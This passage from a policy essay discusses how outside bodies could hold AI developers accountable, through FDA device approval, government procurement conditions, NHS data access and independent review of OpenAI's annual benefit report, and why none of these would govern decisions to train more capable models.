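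They see two kinds of remedy. One is to reduce accountability for some decisions, for instance by giving them to an independent agency, lengthening terms of office or revealing less about how officials decide. The other is to add an overseer who can correct the distortions, though they warn that an overseer can also make matters worse. Revealing less conflicts with the publicity condition of accountability for reasonableness.

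In the example, however, the problem arises because voters can't see which projects worked. Suppose they later found out. The competent ministers approved 15 good projects, and the coin-tossers approved 25 projects, of which about 30%, or 7.5, were good. Two-thirds of the ministers with a successful approval would be competent, so approving a good project would improve a minister's reputation. A body that measured and published results could therefore make accountability work better, even if it had no power to decide which projects go ahead.

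The public knows less about AI than developers do, which is a good reason not to put the release of a model to a popular vote. It is a weaker reason to leave the decision to developers, because they also answer to people who know less than they do. Investors can't easily tell whether a research programme is sound, so a chief executive may release a model early to make the company look ahead of its competitors.

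### Judging part of what a company does

An outside body that can't judge a whole company could still judge some of its claims, either when it has power over the company or when it doesn't need any.

An outside body could most easily start by judging particular uses of AI. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, 76% of them in radiology, according to Rost, who rates the agency strong on accountability. It had authorised none based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The agency tests whether a device is safe and effective for its stated purpose, and an assessor of benefit could also compare the device with the best alternative. The assessor could find that a general-purpose model drafts medical notes better than a cheaper program. It would not learn what happens when the same model writes fraudulent emails,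 or how the model affects the job market, because nobody submits those uses for approval.

Public money gives a judge more power because a company that wants a government contract has a reason to hand over its evidence, as drug companies do for NICE. A finance ministry could refuse to pay for an AI assistant until a trial had shown that it did more good than spending the same money on staff. It could attach the same condition to subsidies and faster grid connections for data centres. This would test whether the public gets value for what it gives, a narrower question than whether the company benefits the public. A developer that sells mainly to consumers and businesses could ignore the process.

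Public data could work in a similar way. The NHS could give a developer access to patients' records only if an independent group approved the purpose and the developer promised to publish its findings. This would test projects that need special data, but it would have little effect on models trained mostly on internet text. It would also face political pressure, because the medicines deal lists Britain's "world leading health data" among the assets that the United States values.

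An assessor could also check what companies say about themselves, which requires no power over them. OpenAI has to publish an annual report on its progress towards benefiting humanity, and a body like the OTA could publish its own assessment of those claims a few months later. It could compare the company's examples with independent trials and list the claims for which the company offered no evidence. This would test the broadest claims, but with the weakest information, and the company would not have to act on the findings.

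None of these bodies would decide whether a company should train a more capable model. A judge would have to make that decision before anyone knew what the model could do, without a product to test or users to study. The judge would have to weigh forecasts, most of them made by the company that wanted to train the model.
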